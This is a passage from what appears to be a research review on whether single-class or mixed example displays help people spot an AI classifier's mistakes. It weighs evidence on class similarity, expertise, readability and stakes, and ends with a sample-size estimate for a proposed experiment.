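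The results for pictures may not hold for text. A person can look over pictures of five birds in a few seconds, but five reviews take much longer to read, and the feature that separates them may not stand out. A user who skims may notice only the labels. Mixed labels could then raise doubt without giving the user any better way to resolve it.

A language model's open-ended answer also has no fixed list of competing classes, so a designer would first have to choose a rival answer, perhaps the model's second choice, and then find real cases where that answer was correct. If the model wrote the examples, they might repeat the mistake the user was trying to catch.

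### Which differences are likely to matter?

There is some evidence for four conditions that might change how well each kind of example works, but it is indirect in each case.

Similarity between classes has the best experimental support. Carvalho and Goldstone found that changing it reversed which order of study worked better. Their participants were learning classes, however, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with people checking an AI's labels.

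Expertise clearly affects how many mistakes people catch. Experts may also gain less from contrast than laypeople do, but this is still a conjecture, because the experiments that compared single-class and mixed displays didn't include a group of experts.

The evidence on readability is that users complained about health records and that people made better estimates with adjusted comparables. This supports helping users see the relevant differences, whichever class the examples come from, but it doesn't show that one class of examples works better than another when data is hard to read.

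The evidence that stakes matter is the weakest. It comes only from how people ranked explanations in a few imagined situations, which also differed in subject and in whether the news was good. Designers should consider how much harm each mistake would do when they choose a display, but that doesn't mean users respond to the display differently when more is at stake.

To find out whether expertise matters in the way that seems likely, researchers would need to show both displays to both kinds of user and compare the gains:

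$$\big(d'_{\text{mixed}} - d'_{\text{single}}\big)_{\text{laypeople}} - \big(d'_{\text{mixed}} - d'_{\text{single}}\big)_{\text{experts}}$$

Such a test would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if laypeople gained 0.24 in sensitivity and experts gained nothing. This assumes that answers would vary as much as in the bird experiment, where the estimated gain among 60 people was 0.24, with a standard error of 0.14. Recruiting 320 expert bird watchers would be difficult, but researchers could instead recruit laypeople and train half of them on the species beforehand.
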